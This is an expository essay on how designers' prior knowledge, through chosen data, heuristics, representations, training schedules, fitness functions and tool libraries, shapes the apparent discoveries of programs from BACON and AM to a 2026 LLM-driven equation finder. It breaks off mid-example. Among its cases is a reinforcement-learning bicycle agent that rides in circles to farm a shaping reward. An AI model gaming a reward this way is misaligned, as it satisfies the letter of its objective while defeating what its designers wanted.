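David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter made this objection in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that much of the difficulty in a discovery is deciding which data matter and how to represent them, and that BACON's designers had done this with hindsight. They doubted that Kepler would have needed so many years if he had started with a tidy list of distances and periods and known what kind of formula to look for.

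BACON's designers had said much of this themselves. In *BACON*, Langley describes the first version, which ran in an artificial two-dimensional universe. The programmer specified the basic attributes, such as position and velocity, and the laws they followed. Langley lists among its limitations that it had special knowledge of which dimensions were useful to generalise over, and that it couldn't handle noise. Bradshaw and colleagues credit later versions with a "modest capacity to ignore noise".

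BACON's designers also say that they debugged the early versions mainly on Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Snell's law of refraction. Finding Kepler's law is therefore weak evidence that BACON would find an unfamiliar law, since the designers would have kept working on the program until it found this one. Joseph Black's law for the temperature of a mixture of two liquids is a better test, because they didn't originally build BACON with it in mind. To find it, BACON had to introduce a new number for each substance, which Black called specific heat. But later versions also had more rules, so a reader would want to know which ones the designers added after they started working on Black's law.

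Some of the data were calculated from the laws the program was supposed to discover. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, gave a version called BACON.5 the currents produced by three batteries and three wires. They had calculated each current by dividing an assumed voltage by an assumed resistance, for example 4.613/1.327 = 3.4763. BACON.5 then recovered Ohm's law, that current is voltage divided by resistance. This is a reasonable way to check that the software works, but it doesn't show that the program could have found the law in Ohm's own measurements.

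BACON.5 found Kepler's law by a different method. It computed successive rates of change until it reached a constant, which indicates that a polynomial fits the data. If no polynomial fitted, it tried powers of the dependent variable. Kepler's law makes P² a multiple of D³, so it belongs to the family of formulas the designers had programmed BACON.5 to search.

Bradshaw and colleagues make a fairly modest claim. They ask whether a few simple rules are *sufficient* to get from the data a scientist had to the law the scientist found, and they treat gathering data and inventing instruments as separate parts of science. The runs support that claim for the last step of the discovery. The runs give much weaker support to the same article's remark that Kepler's law was "a product of pure Baconian induction", because a program that starts with the right two columns can't show how Kepler came to choose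 them.

Tests of newer programs give some idea of how much it helps to have someone else choose the variables. SRSD-Feynman is a set of 120 physics equations for testing programs that find formulas, and a second version adds columns of irrelevant data to each problem. *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for both versions. A program called PySR solved 57 problems in the ordinary version but only 11 with the irrelevant columns. DSR solved 51 in the ordinary version and 52 with the irrelevant columns, so the value of this help depends heavily on the method.

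### AM and the discovery of prime numbers

People gave BACON its data, but a program that does mathematics can generate its own. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) described a program that used heuristics (rules of thumb) to develop new mathematical concepts. The program looked for interesting definitions and conjectures but didn't try to prove anything.

The program AM started with 115 core concepts, mostly about sets, relations and data structures, and about 250 heuristics (Lenat 1979, *AM article for AI Handbook*). Each concept was a form with 25 slots for details such as examples, definitions and generalisations, and most slots were blank at the start. AM used the heuristics to generate tasks, such as "fill in examples of primes", and to attach reasons to each one. It ranked the tasks by the quality of their reasons, carried out the top-ranked task and then repeated the process.

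In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 new concepts, roughly half of which mathematicians already knew well. The concepts included natural numbers, multiplication and primes. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

Lenat prints part of a run in which AM reaches the primes. AM had just defined the divisors of a number and found some examples. Following a heuristic to examine extreme cases, it looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three. All the numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, so AM took their square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors. The user then typed an instruction to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

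AM relied heavily on the heuristic about extreme cases, so it matters where such rules came from. Lenat explains that one can take a known discovery, work backwards to find a general rule that would have led to it, and then collect many such rules and run them forwards. From the primes, for example, he extracts the rule of studying whatever gives a function its extreme values. Applying that rule to the function that counts a number's divisors produces the primes. AM's arrival at a concept is less surprising if its designer had already worked out which rules lead to it.

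Lenat denies that he tuned AM to produce one chain of results. He says that AM reused the same heuristics in different situations, and that he considered it unfair to include a heuristic that could help in only one. For instance, the same heuristics led to unique factorisation when AM broke numbers down by multiplication and to Goldbach's conjecture when it broke them down by addition. This is a good answer to the charge that he planted individual discoveries, but a weaker one to the charge of hindsight, because someone who knows number theory can choose general heuristics that happen to work well there.

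Geometry was a slightly harder test. Lenat added a set of geometric concepts by hand, and AM then defined parallel lines and similar and congruent triangles. But he says the program was bound to propose many implausible conjectures in geometry, because it had no equivalent of a diagram to check them against.

A fair assessment also has to include the misses. About half of the 300 concepts were not well known, and it would help to know whether these were new ideas or junk. Lenat's accounts also differ on the number of hits. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* claims that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, while the later article implies about 150 in a couple of hours.

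#### How much the user guided AM

Lenat says that AM did all of this mathematics alone, while a human user watched and occasionally renamed concepts for his or her own benefit. The printed run is consistent with this. Right after the user introduced the name "Primes", AM turned to the squares of numbers with three divisors. None of the three reasons it gave for this task mentioned the user, and one still used the old name, "Numbers-with-2-divisors".

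So the renaming apparently didn't affect what AM did next, although it did affect how the output reads. A conjecture about "Primes" sounds like a mathematician's work, but the user was the one who recognised AM's concept as the primes. A single excerpt that Lenat chose and lightly edited can't establish that guidance never mattered. Complete logs of several runs without user input would be much better evidence.

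Lenat also describes an experiment in which AM alternated between its best task and a task chosen at random. This slowed the program by a factor of only 2, but in the user's eyes it "totally destroys its credibility as a rational researcher." We would expect about that much slowdown if the random tasks contributed nothing, so AM's ranking was useful. The slower version presumably reached the same concepts, so an observer's impression of a program reveals little about what it can find.

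#### Why AM appeared to work

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance. Lenat concluded that a few hundred general heuristics are enough to guide mathematical research. Readers can't check this conclusion if they can't tell whether the general heuristics or other parts of the code produced the results.

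Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Lenat conceded that he had reported parts of the program carelessly and agreed that the field needed better standards. He and Brown also gave a new explanation, that AM's success owed a great deal to the programming language Lisp.

AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs and made new concepts by changing them slightly. One concept that Lenat supplied was a test of whether two lists are equal. The program checks that their first items match, then applies the same test to the rest of each list, until the lists run out. A single deletion, removing the check on the first items, turns it into a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is very close to the idea of number.

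Lisp and elementary mathematics are closely related, so small changes to a useful Lisp program often produced a useful mathematical concept. If AM had stored each list as a compressed code and tested equality by comparing the codes, deleting part of the program would probably have produced nonsense. The representation therefore contained a lot of supplied knowledge, even though no line of it referred to numbers.

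Lenat's next program, Eurisko, gave this explanation some support. He tried to make it discover new heuristics the way AM had discovered new concepts. The heuristics were much longer pieces of Lisp than the concepts, and small changes to them almost always produced useless rules. Lenat and Brown say that this failure helped them see why AM had succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because good heuristics may be harder to find than good concepts.

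In October 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because it had done interesting and novel things. He also called it a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. That assessment seems fair. Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible, but testing it would have required running AM's heuristics on the same concepts in a different representation.

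### The network that learned the past tense

The order of a program's training examples can also produce a result. Children learning English often say "went" at first, then say "goed" for a while, and later return to "went". Many psychologists took this error as a sign that the child had learned the rule of adding "-ed" and was applying it too widely.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a simple neural network to turn verb stems into past tenses. The network had no explicit rule, only connections that training strengthened or weakened. Its performance on irregular verbs rose, fell and rose again, and during the fall it made errors much like a child's. They argued that a network could reproduce this behaviour without learning a rule of the traditional kind.

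They had trained it in two stages. For the first 10 passes through the data, the network saw only 10 very common verbs, 8 of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and trained the network on all 420 for another 190 passes. The addition raised the proportion of regular verbs from 20% to 80% at once, and the dip came immediately afterward.

A network that sees ten verbs can learn each one more or less separately. When training adds hundreds of regular verbs at once, nearly every correction strengthens the connections that add "-ed", and this overrides what the network had learned about "go" and "come". With more training, it learns the exceptions again.

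Rumelhart and McClelland chose this schedule because they believed children learn the most common verbs first and then acquire many more quite quickly. The dip supports their account of children only if children's vocabularies change in this way. In *On Language and Connectionism*, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) checked this against records of children's speech and found that regular verbs made up roughly half of the verbs throughout, with no sudden increase when the errors began. On that evidence, the dip came from the schedule, and a network trained on such a schedule would probably show one regardless of how children learn.

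In the same year Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever criticised the representation as well as the schedule. The network received each word as a pattern over 460 units rather than as a string of letters or sounds. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds, with the edges of the word marked. Lachter and Bever argued that choices like these, which they called TRICS (for "the representations it crucially supposes"), had built facts about language into a model that was supposed to learn without them. For example, marking the edge of the word makes its last sound easy to pick out, and that sound determines whether the past-tense ending is pronounced as in "walked", "played" or "wanted".

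Later work weakened the objection about the schedule. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman (1991) trained networks with an extra layer of units on a fixed vocabulary of artificial verbs. The networks still got worse at individual irregular verbs for a while and then recovered, because regular and irregular verbs competed for the same connections. These dips in accuracy were smaller and more scattered than the one in the 1986 network, which is arguably closer to what children do. In a 1993 study, they enlarged the vocabulary gradually. Gary Marcus (1995) objected that the errors in that study still depended on changes in the training schedule, and Plunkett and Marchman disagreed.

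So networks of this general kind can produce a dip without a sudden change in the data, but that doesn't make the original dip good evidence. The jump also doesn't explain why the 1986 network gave a sensible past tense to many of the 86 verbs that Rumelhart and McClelland tested it on, none of which it had seen before.

### AI Feynman and the dimensions of a constant

In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published AI Feynman, a more recent program similar to BACON. They took formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and other textbooks, calculated data from each one, added a little noise, and tested whether the program could recover the formula. It recovered nearly all of them. In *AI theorist?*, a commentary on their work, Nemenman (2020) places it in the same field as Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 law-finding program.

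According to Nemenman, the program did well because Udrescu and Tegmark had built some physical intuition into it. It ignored formulas in which the physical dimensions, such as length and time, don't balance, and it tried simple, smooth formulas first. It also looked for symmetries, such as an output that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Finding such a symmetry can greatly shrink the search.

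All of this is sensible in physics, but for the law of gravitation the supplied knowledge went further. The force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is Newton's constant. Udrescu and Tegmark gave the program the correct dimensions of G, which are length³/(mass × time²). Force has dimensions mass × length/time². Suppose the law has the form

F = G^a × (masses to a total power b) × r^c

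The dimensions on both sides have to match, which gives three equations:

- For time, −2 = −2a, so a = 1.
- For mass, 1 = −a + b, so b = 2.
- For length, 1 = 3a + c, so c = −2.

This gives the inverse-square law without any measurements. The program still had to work out how the two masses enter the formula and how the coordinates of the two bodies combine into a distance. But for any formula of this simple type, Udrescu and Tegmark had fixed the inverse-square dependence, the most famous part of the law, before the search began.

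Dimensions are often legitimate background knowledge. A physicist who measures a force and a distance knows their units. But people know the dimensions of G only from the law itself, and Nemenman points out that Newton didn't know them. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the constant would have dimensions length⁴/(mass × time²), and the same calculation would give c = −3.

He also notes that the program needed about a million samples to detect the symmetries in the law of gravitation, and Newton certainly didn't analyse that many. It was also very sensitive to noise, often failing when the relative error was as low as one part in 10,000, a precision few experiments can achieve. BACON's designers had needed clean data for the same reason about forty years earlier.

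Nemenman questions whether the neural network was necessary. Udrescu and Tegmark used it to estimate the output at points where they had no data, so that they could shift two inputs by the same amount and see whether the output changed. Nemenman suggests using pairs of real readings in which the two inputs have shifted by *nearly* the same amount. If the symmetry holds, the change in the output should be proportional to the small difference between the shifts, which linear regression can check. He suspects that this would be more robust, but he didn't test it.

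He thinks AI Feynman is very effective at finding textbook equations from simulated data, but physicists already know that their intuition works for those equations. He doesn't expect biological data to have the same symmetries or follow the same simple formulas, and nobody yet knows what assumptions to supply instead.

### An equation finder whose tools came from its own benchmark

The system Li and colleagues published in October 2026 uses a language model to choose among numerical tools that detect patterns and fit formulas. They began with 25 general tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used these to attempt a series of problems, and whenever it failed, a second copy examined the attempt. If a tool was missing, the second copy wrote one. If the first copy had misused a tool, the second changed the instructions or the rule for choosing the final formula. Li and colleagues kept a change only if the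 system could still solve everything it had solved before. They then froze the library at 33 tools and trained a smaller model, a version of Qwen, to use it.

Some of the new tools contain families of formulas from science textbooks. One family is the Arrhenius law, which describes how a chemical reaction speeds up with temperature T:

rate = A × exp(−E/RT)

Here R is a known constant, so a tool that already has this form built in only has to fit A and E. Finding two numbers is far easier than discovering that the temperature belongs in the denominator of the exponent. Other tools have built-in polynomials for the strain in a material, and curves for processes that level off or oscillate.

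Li and colleagues disclose these families in an appendix on leakage. They report that the tools never receive the target formulas, and that the general-purpose fitters contain no table of answers and no constants taken from a benchmark. They also disclose that the software can take a list of candidate formulas that includes the true one, which they use for separate internal tests and leave empty in the benchmark runs. Outsiders will be able to check these statements when the code comes out. Few of the older projects documented the knowledge they supplied so carefully.

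These checks look for copied answers, but a tool that contains none can still have been built from the test problems. The main benchmark, LSR-Synth, has 129 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Li and colleagues used it and a second set, LSR-Transform, to develop the tools. A failure on a chemistry problem could lead GPT-5.5 to write a tool for that kind of chemistry, and the system would then solve the problem. The headline score of 79.1% on LSR-Synth was therefore not measured on held-out data, meaning data not used in any design choice.

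The system also scored 85.3% on a version of LSR-Synth with different ranges of input values. This doesn't help much, because the 129 formulas are the same, and tools that suit them should still do so when the inputs are larger. Li and colleagues suggest that the score rose because fewer target values were close to zero, where small errors are large in relative terms.

The comparisons with parts of the system removed are more informative. In the versions without a model, a simple program ran every tool once in a fixed order and picked the best formula. The first three columns give the percentage of problems solved. The last column gives the average logarithm of the error on CP3-28, a set of 28 cosmology problems, and lower values are better.

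| Version | LSR-Synth | LSR-Transform | SRSD-Feynman | CP3-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tools, no model | 43.4 | 6.3 | 33.3 | −5.29 |
| Final tools, no model | 77.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 | −6.91 |
| Final tools, untrained model | 66.7 | 63.1 | 59.6 | −6.98 |
| Final tools, trained model | 79.1 | 77.5 | 63.8 | −7.27 |

Li and colleagues didn't use SRSD-Feynman or CP3-28 to develop the tools or train the model. The new tools nearly doubled the score on SRSD-Feynman and cut the typical error on CP3-28 by a factor of about 40, so they are useful beyond the problems that prompted them. The improvement on LSR-Transform was much larger, from 6.3% to 77.5%. This could mean that some tools were specific to the development problems, although the low starting score also left more room to improve.

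SRSD-Feynman may be less independent of LSR-Transform than it looks, because both come from the AI Feynman collection. LSR-Transform rearranges the collection's equations to solve for a different variable, so a tool that GPT-5.5 wrote for a rearranged physics law could help with the original law. Li and colleagues screened the formulas used to train the small model against all the published test formulas for identical expressions, rescaled versions and matching numerical values, but they checked the tools by inspection, which is less strict. The cosmology problems are therefore better evidence.

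The table also shows how much each component contributed. The small model solved none of the LSR-Synth problems without tools, while the tools solved 77.5% of them without a model. Adding the untrained model lowered the score, and adding the trained one raised it by only 1.6 percentage points. The trained model helped more on the hardest SRSD-Feynman problems, raising the score from 45% to 51%. Even there, the system kept the tools' formula unless the model's was better by a fixed margin, so most of the result was already in the library when the model started.

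## Checking the objective

Most of the score of Li and colleagues' equation finder came from a library of tools, which a reader can inspect. Knowledge supplied through an objective is harder to spot. The number 1.5 was visible in the term 9(b − 1.5)², but an objective can also lead to the expected answer without stating it, by rewarding a property that the designer knows the answer has. Designers can also train a model to reproduce a signal and later present that signal as something the model does by itself.

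It helps to ignore the winning answer at first and work out what kind of answer would score highest under the objective. A reader can then check whether different data would have changed the winner.

### A fitness function for the laws of motion

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, tracked the motion of pendulums and carts on springs, then had a program search for formulas that relate the measurements. They reported that it found several laws of mechanics "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry". They made much the same claim in a 2010 prize entry.

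The program used symbolic regression, which starts from random formulas, keeps those with high fitness, and recombines and alters them. Fitness was hard to define because a formula's value can stay constant whatever the data, as with sin²x + cos²x, which always equals 1. Schmidt and Lipson decided that a good formula should also predict how the variables change relative to each other. Suppose x is a position and y a velocity. The data give the ratio of the change in x to the change in y. The estimate of this ratio from a candidate formula f is (∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x), where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. The closer the two ratios, the higher the fitness. For sin²x + cos²x, both rates are zero, so there is no ratio to compare.

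For systems with more than two variables, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) gave a more complicated version in their *Supporting Online Material*. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, proved that this version gives every formula the same perfect score. Let r be the measured ratio dx/dy. The published method replaces the two rates of change with

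δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + r · ∂f/∂x

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (1/r) · ∂f/∂y

Multiplying δf/δx by r gives exactly δf/δy, whatever f is, so the estimated ratio always equals r and agrees perfectly with the data. For the arbitrary formula f = x² + 3y, at a moment when x = 1 and r = 2, ∂f/∂x = 2 and ∂f/∂y = 3. This gives δf/δy = 7 and δf/δx = 3.5, and their ratio is 2.

Schmidt and Lipson checked the method on a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. They put the formula for its energy into the fitness function, cancelled terms, found that the result agreed with the data, and took this as confirmation. Any other formula would have passed too, so the check had a likelihood ratio of 1.

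But the program did find formulas, and a flat fitness function can't guide a search, so the code most likely computed something other than what the supporting material describes. Hillar and Sommer suggest that it kept using ordinary rates of change, as in the two-variable version, and compared the ratios up to a plus or minus sign. The supporting material mentions such a choice of sign, explaining that negating the measured ratio can change the signs in the winning formula, as in the difference between Hamiltonian and Lagrangian equations.

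#### What the plus sign asks for

A weight on a spring shows what this objective rewards. Let x be the weight's position and y = dx/dt its velocity. The spring pulls harder the further the weight moves, so dy/dt = −ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster oscillation. With the plus sign, a formula gets a perfect score if

y · ∂f/∂x + (dy/dt) · ∂f/∂y = 0

Suppose the candidates have the form f = αy² + βx². Then ∂f/∂x = 2βx and ∂f/∂y = 2αy, and the condition becomes

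2βxy − 2αω²xy = 2xy(β − αω²) = 0

This has to hold throughout the motion, so β = αω² and f = α(y² + ω²x²). With α = ½, f is the oscillator's energy per unit mass. Hillar and Sommer tested both the published fitness function and the reconstructed one on Schmidt and Lipson's oscillator data. The published function was flat, as they had predicted, and the reconstructed one peaked at α = 0.5 and β = 3, which corresponds to ω² = 6.

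They conclude that the fitness function "directly incorporates laws of physics", because the plus-sign condition follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. This seems too strong for the oscillator. By the chain rule, the left side of the condition is the rate at which f changes over time, so the condition only requires f to stay constant. The usual equations for fox and rabbit populations also keep a certain quantity constant, and a search with the same objective would find it, with no mechanics involved. The data also mattered, since a stiffer spring would have given a larger β.

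Schmidt and Lipson supplied the idea that some quantity is conserved, and the program found which one. That idea is still knowledge about physics. They begin their article by observing that symmetries and conserved quantities underlie nearly all physical laws, which is presumably why they looked for them.

#### What the minus sign asks for

With a minus sign in the condition, the same calculation gives β = −αω², so f = α(y² − ω²x²). This is the Lagrangian, the energy of motion minus the stored energy. It is important in mechanics, but it swings between positive and negative during every oscillation rather than staying constant. Someone who didn't already know some mechanics would probably have no reason to score it highly.

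Hillar and Sommer show where the mechanics enters. If f = my²/2 − V(x), where m is the mass and V the stored energy, the minus-sign condition reduces to

m · dy/dt = −dV/dx

This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. Their criticism is correct here, but it holds only when the energy of motion has the simple form mẏ²/2. In a double pendulum, the energy of motion also contains a term that multiplies the speeds of the two arms, so the minus-sign condition no longer picks out the Lagrangian.

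The printed two-variable formula has the minus sign, and negating the measured ratio gives the plus sign. A person's choice of sign therefore determines whether the program "discovers" the energy of an oscillator or its Lagrangian.

#### How much remains of the claim

Hillar and Sommer tested their reconstruction only on the oscillator, and it doesn't account for the most impressive result, the energy of the double pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that energy in terms of angles and angular velocities. In that form, neither arm satisfies the plus-sign condition on its own. Only the sum over both arms is zero, which is ordinary conservation of energy. So the real code may have done something different from the reconstruction, and it is unclear how much mechanics that involved.

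Schmidt and Lipson disclosed several other choices that affected the outcome. Given only positions, the program found that a pendulum moves in a circle. It found energy laws when they added velocities, and equations of motion when they added accelerations. Given only chaotic data from the double pendulum, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true at high speed. To get the exact energy law, they had to add data from gentle swings. They also picked the final equation by hand from a list of about ten. This last choice is less worrying because a fixed rule could have made it. In all their experiments, the exact law was the simplest equation at which the accuracy jumped.

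*Science*, which had published the original article, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They don't give the journal's reasons, and anyone can check their proof of flatness in a few lines of algebra, so the rejection is weak evidence against the proof. A bibliography of genetic programming lists a 2009 rebuttal by Schmidt alongside an earlier version of the comment, but the 2012 version doesn't cite or address the rebuttal.

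Whoever had won that exchange, I would still read the evidence as showing that the program found particular formulas from real measurements, and that the phrase "without any prior knowledge" describes the formulas much better than it describes the objective.

### The wormhole experiment

The model's objective in the next case was to copy one signal, and the objective contained no hidden physics. The dispute is about what else the model could do.

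Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2022), in *Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor*, reported sending a quantum message through a system on Google's Sycamore chip in a way that matched travel through a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between distant places. They did not claim to have made a tunnel in physical space. Physicists think some quantum systems have an exact mathematical counterpart that contains gravity, so one event has two descriptions. The best-known example is the SYK model, a collection of particles called fermions that interact in groups of four with random strengths. If an experimenter links two copies in the right way, a message spreads through one copy and reassembles in the other. In the gravitational description, the message has passed through a wormhole.

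The version with 10 fermions has 210 interaction terms, which was too many for the chip. Jafferis and colleagues used machine learning to find a simpler model with nearly the same teleportation signal, meaning how much the output reveals about the input at each moment. The training used the signal for two fermions, ψ¹ and ψ², and produced a model with five terms and seven fermions.

The five-term model gives the right signal for ψ¹ and ψ², which shows that the training worked. The match is poor evidence that the model kept the physics of the original, because the training would have pushed toward it even if the rest of the physics had been lost.

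#### The fermions that nobody trained on

Kobrin, Schuster and Yao (2023), in *Comment on "Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor"*, computed the signal for the other fermions. In the 10-fermion SYK model, every pair gives a single peak at about the same time. In the five-term model, ψ¹ and ψ² do the same, but the signals for the other pairs oscillate strongly and vary widely between pairs.

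They also questioned the claim that the five-term model thermalises, which means roughly that traces of its starting state fade. Jafferis and colleagues had plotted an average over eight fermions, one of which doesn't appear in the model's equation, and the average decayed much as it does in the SYK model. The curves for individual fermions repeatedly fell and rose again, but at different times, so averaging hid the revivals.

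The five terms *commute*, meaning the order in which they act makes no difference. This made the model easy to run but rules out the chaotic mixing that physicists expect of a black hole.

#### The property that was not in the objective

Jafferis and colleagues had a better argument, which was that the five-term model showed a property called size winding even though it wasn't part of the objective. As a message spreads through the system, it becomes a mixture of patterns that involve different numbers of fermions. Each pattern has a phase, an angle like that of a clock hand. In perfect size winding, patterns of the same size have the same angle, and the angle advances steadily with size. Earlier theoretical work had tied this to gravity. Vincent Su, a physicist outside both groups, told Quanta Magazine that it had looked "almost like a smoking gun" (*Wormhole Experiment Called Into Question*).

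But Kobrin and colleagues found that training had little to do with the alignment. When they gave the five terms random strengths, the angles lined up about as well. One reason is that so few angles have to match. In the five-term model, a message that starts on one fermion spreads over just 8 patterns, compared with 512 in the 10-fermion SYK model. One of the 8 is the only pattern of its size, so its angle has no others to match, and at each larger size only two or three angles have to match.

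They did find one possible trace of the training. In all three models that Jafferis and colleagues studied, the angle advanced more steadily for ψ¹ and ψ² than for most of the other fermions. One of the three had terms that did not commute and thermalised more convincingly, but it lacked perfect size winding. None of the three had both convincing thermalisation and perfect size winding.

#### The reply

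Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2023) answered in a *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"*. They argued that the critics had looked at the wrong times. In the model's units, the teleportation happens at about time 2.8, and the revivals come around time 10. They added a sixth term that doesn't commute with the rest, which damped the revivals and hardly changed the signal at time 2.8. This shows that the signal doesn't depend on the terms commuting exactly, but it is weaker evidence about gravity because the altered model still contained all five trained terms.

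They also reported that every fermion shows size winding at some time between 2 and 5. The two fermions that did worst at time 2.8 did well at about time 4, and they were also the slowest to thermalise. They would expect this order, because in the gravitational description a lighter particle is more spread out and takes longer to get through the wormhole. The order is evidence in their favour because the objective contained nothing about it, but the evidence is weak, since a fermion that spreads slowly through the system would probably reach any given pattern late, with or without gravity.

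Their most useful contribution was to generate 1,000 random models of the same form and measure size winding at time 2.8. On the best two fermions, 29% of the random models did as well as the trained one, but on all the fermions only 3% did. With the critics' measure, the figures were 25% and 2%.

Jafferis and colleagues present these numbers as a rebuttal, and they do show that the trained model is better than most. But 29% is a high rate for untrained models. Five random draws would have an 82% chance of including at least one that matched the trained model on its best two fermions. The 3% figure is more impressive, since it would take about 23 draws to have an even chance of a match. However, it doesn't support the claim that all fermions show size winding at different times, because the count fixed the time at 2.8. Testing that claim would require letting each fermion in the random models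 have its own best time too, and the reply doesn't give that figure.

They also say that similar models ought to have similar properties, so the random models have no bearing on whether the trained one behaves gravitationally. This argument seems to hurt their case more than it helps. If many of the random models are gravitational too, the training did not find anything unusual, and if they aren't, size winding in a system this small is not a sign of gravity.

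#### Where the dispute stands

Five independent experts told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that the critique seriously challenged the gravitational interpretation. In July 2025, *Nature*, which had published the original experiment, printed the critique along with a reply from Jafferis and colleagues. The critique's title, *Experiments implementing small commuting models lack gravitational features*, shows that the critics had not softened their view. *Quantum simulation of traversable-wormhole-inspired quantum teleportation* (2026) cites both the critique and the reply. Its full title describes its own model as "chaotic", whereas Kobrin and colleagues said the five-term model was not.

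Hrant Gharibyan, who helped devise the teleportation method, expects researchers to try machine learning again, with an objective that rewards chaotic models whose terms don't commute. That would be sensible, but finding chaos in the trained model would then show little, because the training rewarded it. The evidence would have to come from properties that the objective left out.

### Hints that leave the best answer unchanged

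In the cases so far, adding something to an objective has made the result less informative. Reinforcement learning has one well-understood way to add hints without changing which answer is best. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation.

If the only reward comes at the end of a task, a program may wander for a long time before it gets any. Designers therefore often add small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

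Riding in circles was a good solution to the problem as set. Suppose the hint is worth 1 point per metre of progress, and each lap takes the bicycle 10 metres closer to the goal and then 10 metres further away. Every lap earns 10 points, and the bicycle can keep circling forever. If the hint also subtracted a point for each metre lost, a lap would earn nothing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this into a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the situation is. Whenever the program moves from s to a new situation s′, it receives the extra reward

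γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number such as 0.9 by which the program multiplies a reward once per step of delay. By the theorem, a policy is best with these hints exactly when it is best without them.

A path of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, shows why. The hints along it, with later ones discounted, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

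The intermediate terms cancel. If the path ends at s₃ and the designer has set the potential there to zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the program started, so the hints can't favour one route over another.

They can't do so even when they are bad hints. Suppose a program can get from S to the goal G in two steps through A or in three steps through B and C. Reaching G earns 10 points, and γ is 0.9. The designer wrongly thinks the longer route is better and sets Φ to 2 at S, 1 at A, 6 at B, 8 at C and 0 at G.

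| Route | Discounted reward for arriving | Discounted hints, step by step | Sum of hints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, G | 9.0 | −1.1, −0.9 | −2.0 | 7.0 |
| S, B, C, G | 8.1 | 3.4, 1.08, −6.48 | −2.0 | 6.1 |

The short route scores 0.9 more than the long one with or without the hints. If the designer had instead added a 2-point bonus for going to B, the long route would have scored 10.1 and beaten the short one.

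Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any hints that depend on the situation and the action but don't have this form will change the best policy in at least one task. Such hints may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that separately.

#### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem is about the best policy, which a real program may never find. Hints can speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good they are. In the example, the first hint is 3.4 on the long route and −1.1 on the short one, so a program that is still learning would tend to wrongly take the long route, and it may still be doing so if training stops early.

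The potential also has to be zero wherever a task ends. If the designer cuts off every attempt after one step, the 3.4 points the program got for going to B are never subtracted. If the original reward was a poor description of what the designer wanted, the hints leave that mistake in place.

Hints of this form can also contain the entire answer, which matters more for judging a result. Suppose the designer already knows the most that a program can earn from each situation and uses those amounts as the potential. In the example they are 9 at S, 10 at A, 9 at B and 10 at C. Going from S to A then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and going from S to B earns 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. The program can pick the better route from its first move, without ever having to reach the goal. The theorem still holds and the short route is still best, but the program got that answer from the designer's hints.

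Many reinforcement learning programs keep a table of estimates of how much each action will earn, and update it as they go. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (2003), Eric Wiewiora showed that, given the same experience, such a program learns exactly the same thing whether the designer gives it these hints or adds Φ to its initial estimates.

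## Checking the template and the starting point

A guess at the answer can produce a result through rewards or starting estimates, or when researchers use it only to select or align their data. In the latter case, they never add the guess to the average they compute, so the result appears to come from the data alone.

### A calculation with flipped signs

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check this. The template x can be any list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, so its length is 1. The spreadsheet generates M noise vectors, each a list of d numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each noise vector n, it calculates the overlap with the template by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the overlap is negative, it reverses the sign of every entry in n, so that n points toward the template. Finally, it averages the vectors.

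Here are four made-up vectors and the template (1, 0), for which the overlap is just the first entry.

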